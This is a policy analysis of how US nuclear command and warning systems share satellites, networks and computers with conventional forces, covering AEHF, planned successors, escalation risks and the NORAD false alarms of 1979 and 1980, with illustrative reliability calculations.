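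This is hard to dispute, but it justifies less sharing than Richard's other arguments do. Nuclear planners need current information about aircraft, tankers and targets, but they can receive a copy of it from the conventional network without sending any orders over that network. Richard's own example shows that nuclear and conventional orders can stay separate, since the same bomber can receive them through different command paths. The planners would still be exposed to errors in the copy, such as a false entry that might lead them to count on a bomber that is out of fuel or thousands of miles away.

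### More routes for a message

If a nuclear message can travel over conventional satellites and radios as well as dedicated ones, an enemy has to cut every link to stop it. At the same hearing, General James Dickinson, then head of Space Command, said the Starlink service in Ukraine showed how much redundancy a very large group of satellites could provide. He was speaking about commercial satellites in general and did not propose sending nuclear orders over them.

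The value of an extra route depends on whether it fails at the same times as the existing one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a channel, meaning a complete route from sender to receiver, fails to deliver a message with probability p = 0.01, or once in 100 attempts. If a second channel is equally reliable and fails independently, both fail with probability p × p = 0.0001, so adding it makes failure 100 times less likely.

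Now suppose that a share b of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both, such as a common power supply or the same faulty software. These are common-cause failures, in which one event disables several channels that were supposed to back each other up. Each channel fails for its own separate reasons with probability (1 − b)p, and the common cause strikes with probability bp. The chance of losing both is then approximately:

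((1 − b)p)² + bp

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, b = 0.1 and the result is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.00108. This is less than a ninth of the risk with one channel, but about eleven times the risk with two independent channels. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 |
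| Two independent channels | 0.0001 |
| Two channels, with a tenth of failures common to both | 0.00108 |
| Three channels, with a tenth of failures common to all | 0.00100 |
| One good channel, plus an independent one that fails one time in ten | 0.001 |

A third channel with the same weakness adds almost nothing, because the common cause disables it too. A less reliable channel can add more if it fails independently. In the last row, the backup fails ten times as often as the main channel, yet the pair is slightly more reliable than two good channels that share a tenth of their failures. An old radio with its own power supply and software may therefore be a better backup than another modern link through the same routers.

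This partly supports Richard. A conventional network can be a useful backup without meeting nuclear standards, provided it fails for different reasons than NC3 does. But a network that fails independently of NC3 in peacetime may fail at the same time in war, if an enemy attacks both or one nuclear explosion damages equipment in both.

Suppose that during a nuclear attack a hardened link fails one time in ten, while an unprotected conventional link fails 99 times in 100. Even if the two fail independently, adding the conventional link reduces the chance of losing contact only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Richard said that conventional command and control does not have to withstand the worst threats. The extra links would therefore help most with everyday faults and early in a crisis, and could help very little in a nuclear war.

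Saving money can also eliminate the extra route. If the military keeps a dedicated nuclear link and adds a conventional one, it gets a second route for less than the price of another dedicated link. But if it later retires the dedicated link because the conventional one seems to work well, it is left with one route, built to a lower standard. An official who promises both savings and redundancy should be able to say which equipment the military will keep.

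Nobody outside the government can estimate b for the real networks, and engineers inside it could easily miss a shared component. Common causes have cut communications before, including at a US missile field in 2010 and on the Viasat satellite network in 2022. A deliberate attack on both networks at once would give a better estimate of b than a diagram, because it could expose connections that nobody had drawn. At the 2022 hearing, Senator Angus King urged Dickinson to ask General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, to attack Dickinson's systems "and see how it goes". King made the same suggestion to Richard but moved on before Richard could respond. Richard later told Rounds that nuclear command had never been better protected, citing work over the previous six to eight months, and offered to explain in closed session.

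### False reports and missed ones

Extra routes help positive control by making an order or warning more likely to get through. Negative control also requires that false information not get through, so an extra source can do harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two independent feeds report missile launches. On any day without an attack, each has a 0.0001 probability of giving a false report, so one feed alone would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years. Each feed would also miss a real attack one time in 100.

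Officers who act on a report from either feed will rarely miss an attack, but they will receive almost twice as many false reports as they would with a single feed. If they wait until both feeds agree, false reports will be extremely rare, but they will miss nearly twice as many attacks as with a single feed.

| Rule (illustrative, with independent feeds) | False report, on a day without an attack | Missed report, when there is an attack |
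|---|---|---|
| Rely on one feed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Accept either of two | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Require both | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 50 |
| Require any two of three | About 3 in 100 million | About 3 in 10,000 |

The last row supports adding sensors. With three independent feeds, officers can require two to agree and have far fewer missed attacks and false alarms than with one. A conventional sensor supplying the third feed would make nuclear warning more reliable.

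But the improvement depends even more on independence than it did for message routes. If a tenth of false reports come from a cause common to both feeds, such as the software that processes their data, the chance that both are false on the same day rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100,000. This is a thousandfold increase, compared with elevenfold for the message channels. It is larger because independent false reports so rarely coincide that the common cause accounts for almost all the cases. Adding a third feed that shares the cause leaves the chance of a false agreement at about 1 in 100,000.

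Real warning officers also use judgment in the final assessment rather than following such a mechanical rule. How long they can wait for a second report depends on how soon the president has to decide. Some analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes, but Richard told Senator Mark Kelly that the country does not have to respond to threats in minutes and that he was "not allowed" to put a president in that position. Richard may have been thinking of submarines at sea, which could still retaliate after an attack. If a president is willing to wait for that reason, officers can insist on agreement between sensors at less risk. A president who wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed may have to act on one feed.

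Adding a path is a better tradeoff for orders than for warnings, because launch crews can check an order's codes. They can accept the message from whichever route delivers it first, so a conventional route adds another chance of delivery with little risk of a false order. But each new sensor feed that can raise an alarm by itself adds its own false alarms to the total.

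## Satellites that carry nuclear and conventional messages

The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites are the best-documented case of a transport layer that nuclear and conventional forces already share. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) reports that AEHF provides many of the links for nuclear command. It also serves high-priority conventional users on land, at sea and in the air. The six satellites, launched between 2010 and March 2020, replaced a Cold War system called Milstar. The U.S. Air Force declared AEHF ready for initial use in July 2015.

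Nuclear users need AEHF to send Emergency Action Messages, connect the president with commanders and receive reports from the forces. Conventional users send orders and data over it when they expect an enemy to jam ordinary satellites. The two groups' messages are encrypted separately but depend on the same antennas, processors and solar power.

### How AEHF resists attack

A jammer's noise can drown out signals going up to the satellite, which affects everyone using the same satellite antenna, or signals coming down, which affects only receivers near the jammer. According to the *Satellite Jamming Primer*, jamming does no physical damage and is entirely reversible.

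AEHF signals hop rapidly among many frequencies in a sequence that the enemy does not know. If there are 1,000 channels, the enemy can spread its jamming power over all of them, with a thousandth in each, or jam a few and hit only an occasional hop, leaving small gaps that error-correcting codes can repair. The satellites also use narrow beams, so a jammer outside the beam has little effect, and they decode each signal on board instead of rebroadcasting it with the noise.

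Radiation from a nuclear explosion can destroy a satellite's electronics, so AEHF's builders use hardened parts. When an explosion disturbs the upper atmosphere, it also disrupts signals at AEHF's extremely high frequencies less than signals at lower ones. The satellites can pass messages directly to one another, so a message can cross the world even if an enemy has destroyed ground stations along the way.

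None of this protects a satellite from being hit. The AEHF satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, where each stays above the same point on the equator, so an enemy always knows where to find them. Nobody can yet repair or refuel them there.

Aircraft need special terminals to use the system. Defense Daily reports that one family, FAB-T, has a version for the E-4B and E-6B command aircraft and another for B-52 bombers and RC-135 reconnaissance planes. The terminals must withstand nuclear effects and work with Milstar, AEHF and AEHF's nuclear successor. Boeing won the contract in 2002, but the Air Force reopened the competition after doubts about Boeing's performance and chose Raytheon in 2014. Hays and Mineiro write that the program fell more than a decade behind schedule under Boeing. Raytheon did not win a $625 million contract for the B-52 and RC-135 terminals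 until 2023, so bomber crews may have had to rely on other links for much longer than planners intended.

### The routes that remain

| Route if AEHF fails | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency radio, from the ground or the E-6B | Short orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews | Slow, and mostly one-way |
| Cables to command posts and missile fields | Voice and data in both directions | Serves fixed sites, which an enemy can attack |
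| Airborne command posts | Relay of orders, and direct launch of land-based missiles | Aircraft must be aloft and within range |
| Other satellites | Voice and data over long distances | Usually less protection from jamming and radiation |

If AEHF failed, the president could probably still get an order to his forces over these routes, but he might have trouble consulting a commander on an aircraft or hearing back from a bomber crew. An Emergency Action Message of 150 characters contains about 1,200 bits, so a radio link that carries 50 bits per second could send it in 24 seconds. A heavily compressed voice call needs about 2,400 bits per second, 48 times as much capacity.

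James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers aircraft the least vulnerable of the communication routes, but he warns in *For Better or for Worse* (2019) that very fast long-range air-defense missiles could threaten them too. He adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left US nuclear command with fewer backups.

### An AEHF satellite in a regional war

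In a conventional war between the United States and China over Taiwan, China might jam the less protected satellites, and US ships and aircraft in the western Pacific might then move their most urgent messages to AEHF.

China first tries to jam the beam that covers the fighting. If it succeeds, ships and aircraft in that area lose some or all of their AEHF links. Nuclear users lose very little, because missile crews in Montana are outside the beam, submarines can still receive orders by very low frequency radio, and the president can still hold a conference from Washington. A bomber flying near Taiwan may lose contact, although in this war it would probably be carrying conventional weapons.

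US operators would notice the noise and know which terminals had lost the signal, and they might be able to locate the jammer. Because the jamming covers only the war zone and stops when the transmitter is turned off, US officials have good reason to think its purpose is conventional.

If the jamming fails, China might try to disable the satellite instead. Strong protection against jamming could encourage this by leaving an attacker with fewer mild options. China may have the means to do it. In 2022 its Shijian-21 satellite towed a dead satellite into a higher orbit, and Hays and Mineiro think a similar craft might be able to grab or disable an uncooperative one. The Department of Defense also believes that China probably intends to develop missiles that can reach geostationary orbit.

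The damage now extends far beyond Taiwan, because a satellite in geostationary orbit can cover about 40 percent of the Earth's surface. Every AEHF user that depends on this satellite loses the link, including command aircraft and any nuclear bombers in the area. Neighboring satellites may fill some of the gap, and operators could move another satellite into place, though that might take days or longer. The nuclear chain still works because submarines and missile crews have other routes, but it has less capacity and one fewer backup.

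Officials would know when the satellite went silent and which forces had lost contact. Tracking sensors might show a Chinese craft nearby. If they showed none, the cause could be a cyberattack, a laser or an ordinary breakdown. War on the Rocks reports that Britain has warned an international working group that satellites jamming other satellites, even as an experiment, could cause misunderstanding and unintended escalation.

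Even proof that China was responsible for the attack would not establish its motive. Chinese commanders may have wanted only to cut off the US fleet, and may not have considered the nuclear users. They may have wanted to frighten the United States with the threat of escalation. Or they may be preparing to use nuclear weapons and want to slow the American response. Beijing could tell Washington that the attack was purely conventional, but it would have reason to say so in all three cases.

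US officials would have to judge the motive from other evidence, such as whether Chinese nuclear forces were moving. Some invented numbers show how much the attack itself should change their minds. Before it, they think there is a 1 percent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike. They believe China would attack this satellite with 90 percent probability if it were preparing one, and 30 percent if it were fighting only a conventional war. After the attack, by Bayes' rule, the chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike is:

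(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

The risk of nuclear attack has tripled to 3 percent. A conventional motive is still far more likely, but a president might not find that reassuring.

### Acton's three paths to escalation

In his 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement", Acton explains how such an attack could lead to nuclear war. He summarizes the article in the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018). He calls an attack like the one on the AEHF satellite "incidental" because one side strikes a dual-use system to hurt conventional operations and harms nuclear command in the process. He describes three ways such an attack could escalate.

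The first is misinterpreted warning, in which the victim mistakes the attack for preparation to use nuclear weapons. In Acton's example, Russia might attack missile-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past US defenses in Europe. US officials might think Russia was clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

This is less likely if the only loss is an AEHF satellite. Destroying one would not stop US submarines from retaliating, so it would be a poor way to begin a disarming attack. The loss would look much worse if missile-warning satellites and the E-6B's bases came under attack the same day. This could easily happen in a conventional war, because all of these targets also support conventional forces or are near targets that do.

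The second is the damage-limitation window. US strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before launch. Limiting damage would require sensors to find mobile missiles and early-warning systems to guide missile defenses. If China began to degrade these systems, US leaders might fear they could no longer limit the damage by the time the war became nuclear. They could feel pressure to act sooner even if they believed China's attack was purely conventional.

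AEHF matters less here than reconnaissance and warning satellites, but a bomber crew hunting mobile missiles would need a way to receive new targets. The argument also depends on US leaders believing that they could destroy enough Chinese missiles to make a difference. If they doubt that, losing the satellite gives them little reason to attack quickly.

The third is crisis instability, the fear that an enemy is about to destroy one's nuclear forces. Acton connects this mainly to US attacks on Chinese or Russian systems. It hardly applies to an attack on AEHF, since US submarines would survive. But the United States might respond to that attack by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside China, and Chinese leaders might then fear for their own nuclear forces. If they dispersed their mobile missiles to protect them, US officials might think China was preparing to fire them. Acton thinks this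 danger would grow if China adopted a plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, which it appears to be considering.

Acton thinks US leaders would be more likely to make nuclear threats or order conventional strikes than to use nuclear weapons, though either step could still widen the war. If they did use nuclear weapons, he thinks a limited strike meant to frighten the enemy would be more likely than an attempt to disarm it. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command. Acton calls that threat disproportionate and says adversaries might dismiss it as bluster.

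### Surviving routes and deterrence

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that writers on entanglement have exaggerated its danger. They say most theories of this danger rely on a false dilemma in which a leader must "use or lose" his nuclear weapons. A leader who fears a disarming attack can also negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons or send submarines to sea. Launching nuclear weapons at a country that can retaliate would probably bring on the attack he feared. Kroenig and Massa also examined the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War, and India and Pakistan, and found no case in which dual-use systems led to nuclear escalation.

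This is a strong reply to crisis instability, but a weaker one to Acton's other two paths. A president could misread the loss of a satellite, or fear losing the chance to limit damage, without believing that he was about to lose his own weapons. The historical cases also provide little evidence about AEHF, because none included an attack on a satellite that carried another country's nuclear orders. Kroenig and Massa focus mostly on weapons such as bombers and missiles. They accept that threatened states might put forces on alert or let more people authorize a launch, and that this could raise the risk of an accident.

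The surviving routes strengthen the reply. A president who knows he can still reach his submarines can wait for evidence about the cause and ask what else China has hit. This advantage shrinks with each further loss, and no one outside the government knows how many routes US leaders would need to feel safe waiting.

Shared use might also deter the attack. Kroenig and Massa argue that dual-use weapons add to the targets an enemy must destroy in a disarming strike, which makes such a strike less tempting. This argument does not apply to AEHF, since sharing a satellite adds users without adding satellites. A better argument is that China might not attack AEHF for fear of a nuclear response, in which case conventional forces would be relying on the nuclear mission to protect their communications.

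This works only if the attacker knows about the satellites' nuclear role and takes the risk seriously. Hays and Mineiro write that Washington and Moscow developed a shared understanding during the Cold War that interfering with nuclear command was dangerous, but that Washington and Beijing have no such understanding. Chinese leaders may even find the uncertainty useful. Russian caution is not guaranteed either. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write in *Entanglement* (2017) that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger that a conventional war could escalate by accident.

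Acton proposes educating US officers as part of the remedy. Officers who know that an attack on a dual-use satellite may have a conventional purpose are less likely to overreact, and if they also know that their own attacks could be misread, they may choose different targets. This education is inexpensive and requires no treaty, but its lessons would be harder to remember during a war.

### Separate successors for nuclear and tactical users

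The United States now plans to undo some of the sharing. Between 2017 and 2019, the Air Force made a series of decisions that would put nuclear and non-nuclear communications on different satellites. The change could affect the risk of nuclear war, but *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (Wilson and Rumbaugh, 2023) attributes it more to purchasing reforms and bureaucratic dynamics than to a strategic choice by US leaders.

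Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) will take over AEHF's nuclear role. The U.S. Air Force described it in budget documents as a jam-resistant system that can survive nuclear effects and serve users worldwide, including in the Arctic, which geostationary satellites cover poorly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Boeing won a $2.4 billion contract in July 2025 to build up to four satellites. In July 2026 the Space Force awarded Sphinx Defense $287 million for software to plan how forces use the satellites.

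Work on the tactical satellites has also started. *Viasat Secures PTS-G U.S. Space Force SSC Swarm 1 Contract* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Viasat won a contract in June to build and launch the first satellites of the Protected Tactical Satcom-Global program. AEHF will keep serving both nuclear and conventional users, since the Space Force does not expect ESS to replace it until the 2030s.

To see what the split could change in the earlier calculation, suppose that China has little reason to attack a nuclear-only satellite in a conventional war, so the chance of an attack in such a war falls from 30 percent to 1 percent. The other invented numbers stay the same.

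| Satellite (illustrative) | Chance that China attacks it | If it does, chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by nuclear and conventional users | About 31% | About 3% |
| Nuclear users only | About 2% | About 48% |

An attack on a nuclear-only satellite is much less likely than an attack on one that also carries conventional messages, but far more frightening. Separating nuclear from conventional satellite communications therefore leaves fewer chances for misunderstanding but makes each one more dangerous, because an accidental failure or a stray wartime attack would alarm US officials more than it would today.

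The benefit also depends on keeping conventional users off ESS. Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award* (2026) describes ESS as the next generation of nuclear command, but also says it will help leaders control "U.S. forces globally", without limiting this to nuclear forces. If China jammed the tactical satellites, conventional commanders would want to use the better-protected ones. The two missions could then share a satellite again during a war, when an adversary would have the most reason to attack it.

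ESS also keeps nuclear messages on a few expensive geostationary satellites. In 2017, General Hyten called the missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" and said that STRATCOM would stop supporting the purchase of such satellites.

### Large constellations

The alternative is to spread the messages over hundreds of smaller satellites. Hays and Mineiro quote General Chance Saltzman, the Space Force's chief of space operations, who asked in 2023 how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command used 400 of them. Destroying one would remove a quarter of 1 percent of the fleet, compared with a sixth for one of the six AEHF satellites, so officials would have less reason to panic over a single loss.

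The Space Force is already buying large networks. In May it awarded SpaceX nearly $2.3 billion for a "Space Data Network Backbone" (Wolfe, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*, 2026). In July SpaceX prepared to launch 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency, which buys batches of small satellites for low orbit (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to launch 21 communications satellites for the Space Development Agency*, 2026). Officials have not announced that either network will carry nuclear orders.

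Having many satellites helps against missiles and jammers, which attack one satellite or area at a time. It helps much less against common-cause failures, since all 400 satellites may run the same software and take commands from the same control centers. More conventional users would also mean more terminals to secure and more reasons for an enemy to attack the network.

A nuclear explosion in low orbit would be another common cause of failure. Hays and Mineiro write that one detonation could increase radiation in parts of the belts around the Earth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Most or all low-orbit satellites without special protection would fail within weeks to months. They estimate the direct financial damage at nearly $500 billion. Because the explosion would kill nobody directly and would happen outside any country's territory, an enemy might consider it a relatively restrained use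 of a nuclear weapon. Because the satellites would not all fail immediately, the network might still carry urgent orders in the first hours, but it could not support nuclear forces through a long war.

Hays and Mineiro recommend hardening any low-orbit satellites that support nuclear command. Hardening every satellite would make each one cost more, and their low cost makes it possible to buy hundreds. *Resilience from Above* (Garretson, 2026) lists other measures, including clearing radiation from the belts, launching replacements quickly, keeping hardened spares in orbit, and using aircraft or ground links to fill the gaps.

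Hays and Mineiro fear that nuclear needs will lose priority. Most users of a large constellation want cheap satellites soon, and only a small group needs them to work during a nuclear war. The agencies that buy the satellites do not specialize in nuclear command. The Space Force told the House Armed Services Committee in a 2026 statement that the new approach to purchasing favors speed and "minimum viable products" that engineers improve later. That is sensible for most communications, but a nuclear link has to work the first time a president needs it.

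Dedicated nuclear programs can be neglected too. Hays and Mineiro cite the long delay to the FAB-T terminals as a sign of how little attention nuclear command received after the Cold War. That delay began well before the Space Force started buying hundreds of satellites.

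## Missile warning: the computer faults of 1979 and 1980 and today's shared sensors

Computers combine data from satellites and radars and display warnings of attack on screens in a few command posts. In 1979 and 1980, faults in the computers at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado filled those screens with Soviet missiles that did not exist. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use computers chosen for the whole military, so this was also an early case of nuclear warning running on shared equipment.

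### The warning network in 1980

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD's inside Cheyenne Mountain, Strategic Air Command's (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that center's backup in Maryland. SAC ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how data reached these posts. Infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which looked out to sea for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four. The other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, sent data only to NORAD. NORAD analyzed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's count of submarine-launched missiles with readings straight from the sensors.

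The satellites often picked up heat that had nothing to do with an attack. Duty officers discussed doubtful readings in a missile display conference. They held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, plus 147 about possible threats to North America. If the danger looked real, they could move to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and allowed precautions such as preparing command aircraft for takeoff. The last step was a missile attack conference with the president, but nobody had ever called one.

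### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter. Officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began alert procedures, and the Pentagon center convened a threat assessment conference.

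Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, Brown wrote, because they had data directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles.

Brown reported that officials conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. The two figures may cover different intervals.

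Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. The memo is better evidence because Brown wrote it for the president within two weeks of the incident, though he had some reason to play the incident down.

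Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure but could not. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

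Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. But test data passed as real twice more in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, a computer at a new radar processed a simulated target as real. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia caused simulated satellite data to be sent out as genuine.

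Neither error led to military action. Under the new precautions, all participants in the satellite test had received 72 hours' notice and were on an open telephone line. Test data still leaked, but these precautions helped the participants recognize the problem immediately.

### June 1980: a failed chip

The next fault was in the equipment that carried NORAD's results to the other posts. NORAD tested its lines to them by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled these messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a post that should have received 000 might receive 002 or 200.

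The first sign came on May 28. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, reports that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the Maryland post's showed 9,000. The numbers vanished after about six seconds, and nobody raised an alert.

False alarms returned in the early hours of June 3, 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night from records that differ on some details. The times below are Eastern and approximate.

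| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen cleared | NORAD reported all clear, and SAC told crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
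| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon: 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference, and NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon moved to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
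| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

The president's emergency command aircraft also taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to Brown. The senior watch officer at the Pentagon told the crew to hold there.

(Brzezinski himself reportedly received a telephone call in the middle of the night about 2,200 incoming missiles. A well-known memoir dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball places it on June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm came at night and his military assistant, William Odom, wrote afterward that he had monitored the conference call.)

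Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, and the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce. The posts were also seeing different numbers, which would have matched if the chip had sent everyone the same error.

NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false counts. This helped its staff recognize that nothing was wrong with the sensors, but they could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

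Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer moved to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had already rejected the data and the higher-level conference set off new precautions. The Pacific command aircraft took off because of the conference and stayed in the air for several hours.

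NORAD next put its computers back into the June 3 configuration to find the fault, and added software that was supposed to catch it. The fault returned on the afternoon of June 6, and the software missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the Maryland post's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

NORAD formally rejected the report after three and a half minutes, according to its chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). False numbers kept appearing for about another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first appeared. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference this time.

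Brown had found the November incident mostly reassuring. He now told Carter that the new incidents weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that after repeated false alarms, officers might ignore a real one.

The explanation was also not quite complete. Engineers concluded that the chip was to blame, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside this statement. A chip that inserts 2s does not explain the false counts of 9,000 missiles on May 28 and 6 on June 6.

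### How NORAD changed the system

As an immediate remedy, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This protected it from any other flaws in the main system, but its staff lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

NORAD then replaced the imitation attack warnings with ordinary test messages and gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending to others. It also added an error check. The sending computer attaches a number calculated from the message, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed after it was sent. This check would catch a count that a chip altered in transit, but not one that was already wrong when the message was written.

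SAC also changed its rules. On June 3, its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterward, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machines' error and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. But in 1985 GAO, Congress's auditor, told a committee that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

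The senators are probably right about June 1980, when relations with Moscow were bad but no war was under way and the sensors showed nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that a false alarm could have gone worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On March 15, 1980, for example, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one briefly looked as if it might be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed during that launch, officers checking NORAD's numbers against the satellite data would have found a real missile in both.

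### What the auditors blamed on shared computers

The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) was meant to give the president and commanders around the world up-to-date intelligence and warning. In 1970, the Joint Chiefs began to standardize its computers across all the major commands, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981). NORAD concluded that the computers would not be adequate for its work but had to use them in 427M, the warning system it was developing.

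GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the standard Honeywell computers were poorly suited to processing data as it arrived, which is most of what a warning center does. NORAD's programmers had to write extra software to compensate, which cost nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of the command's software resources. Because the machines were also too small, NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements and used less accurate calculations to track most of the 4,000-odd objects in orbit.

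The auditors put equal weight on poor management. Eight contractors worked on 427M under four Air Force contract offices, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the program's managers to move to Colorado Springs. The system was due to be ready for initial use in 1976, but in 1981 the Air Force was still expecting to reach that point in November of that year.

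GAO gave a different explanation for the false alarms.

| Problem | What GAO blamed | Did it blame the standard computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year delay | Divided management and unsuitable computers | Yes |
| Postponed warning functions and less accurate tracking | Computers with too little capacity | Yes |
| False attack of November 1979 | Testing on the live system | No |
| False counts of June 1980 | A faulty component, line tests that looked like attack warnings, and too few checks on outgoing messages | No |

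The failed chip may not have been in one of the standard computers. Brown traced the fault to a minicomputer that prepared NORAD's data for transmission. GAO's contractor chart lists Data General as the supplier of "interface processors" and Honeywell as that of the main machines.

Unnamed officials blamed the choice of computer more directly. In *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, a newspaper article about another official report, they said that WWMCCS warning computers had often failed because the Pentagon bought the wrong system. That may be true of WWMCCS in general, but GAO's account of the 1979 and 1980 alarms is more convincing because it traces each one to a specific fault.

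Hart and Goldwater also criticized the federal rules for buying computers as slow, and wanted missile warning exempted from them. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the alarms. Representative Jack Brooks, who had asked GAO to investigate, had a stake in the answer because the rules came from a law known as the Brooks Act.

The standard computers may still have contributed indirectly to the alarm of November 1979, although GAO did not draw that link. The unsuitable machines helped delay 427M, so NORAD was still developing and testing it while relying on it for warning. NORAD officials had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test center for $16 million. With suitable computers, NORAD might have finished the work earlier, or at least had $3 million more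 each year to spend on testing.

GAO recommended that the defense secretary exempt NORAD from the Joint Chiefs' order and let it buy computers that met its own needs. It suggested that these computers should still be able to exchange data with WWMCCS. The designers of CJADC2 have the same option. A warning center can send its reports in a common format without running the common software, so a flaw in that software would not disable the center along with the software's users.

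### Today's sensors and their users

The United States still detects launches with infrared satellites and confirms them with ground radars, but more people now use the data. If a regional enemy fires a missile at a US air base, the local commander needs to know where it will land so that people can take shelter. A missile defense crew needs to know where to point its radar, and NORAD needs to know whether the missile is heading for North America. All three may rely on the same satellite's detection.

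The successors to these satellites are called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes satellites in elongated orbits that will watch the northern hemisphere and send data to command centers almost immediately.

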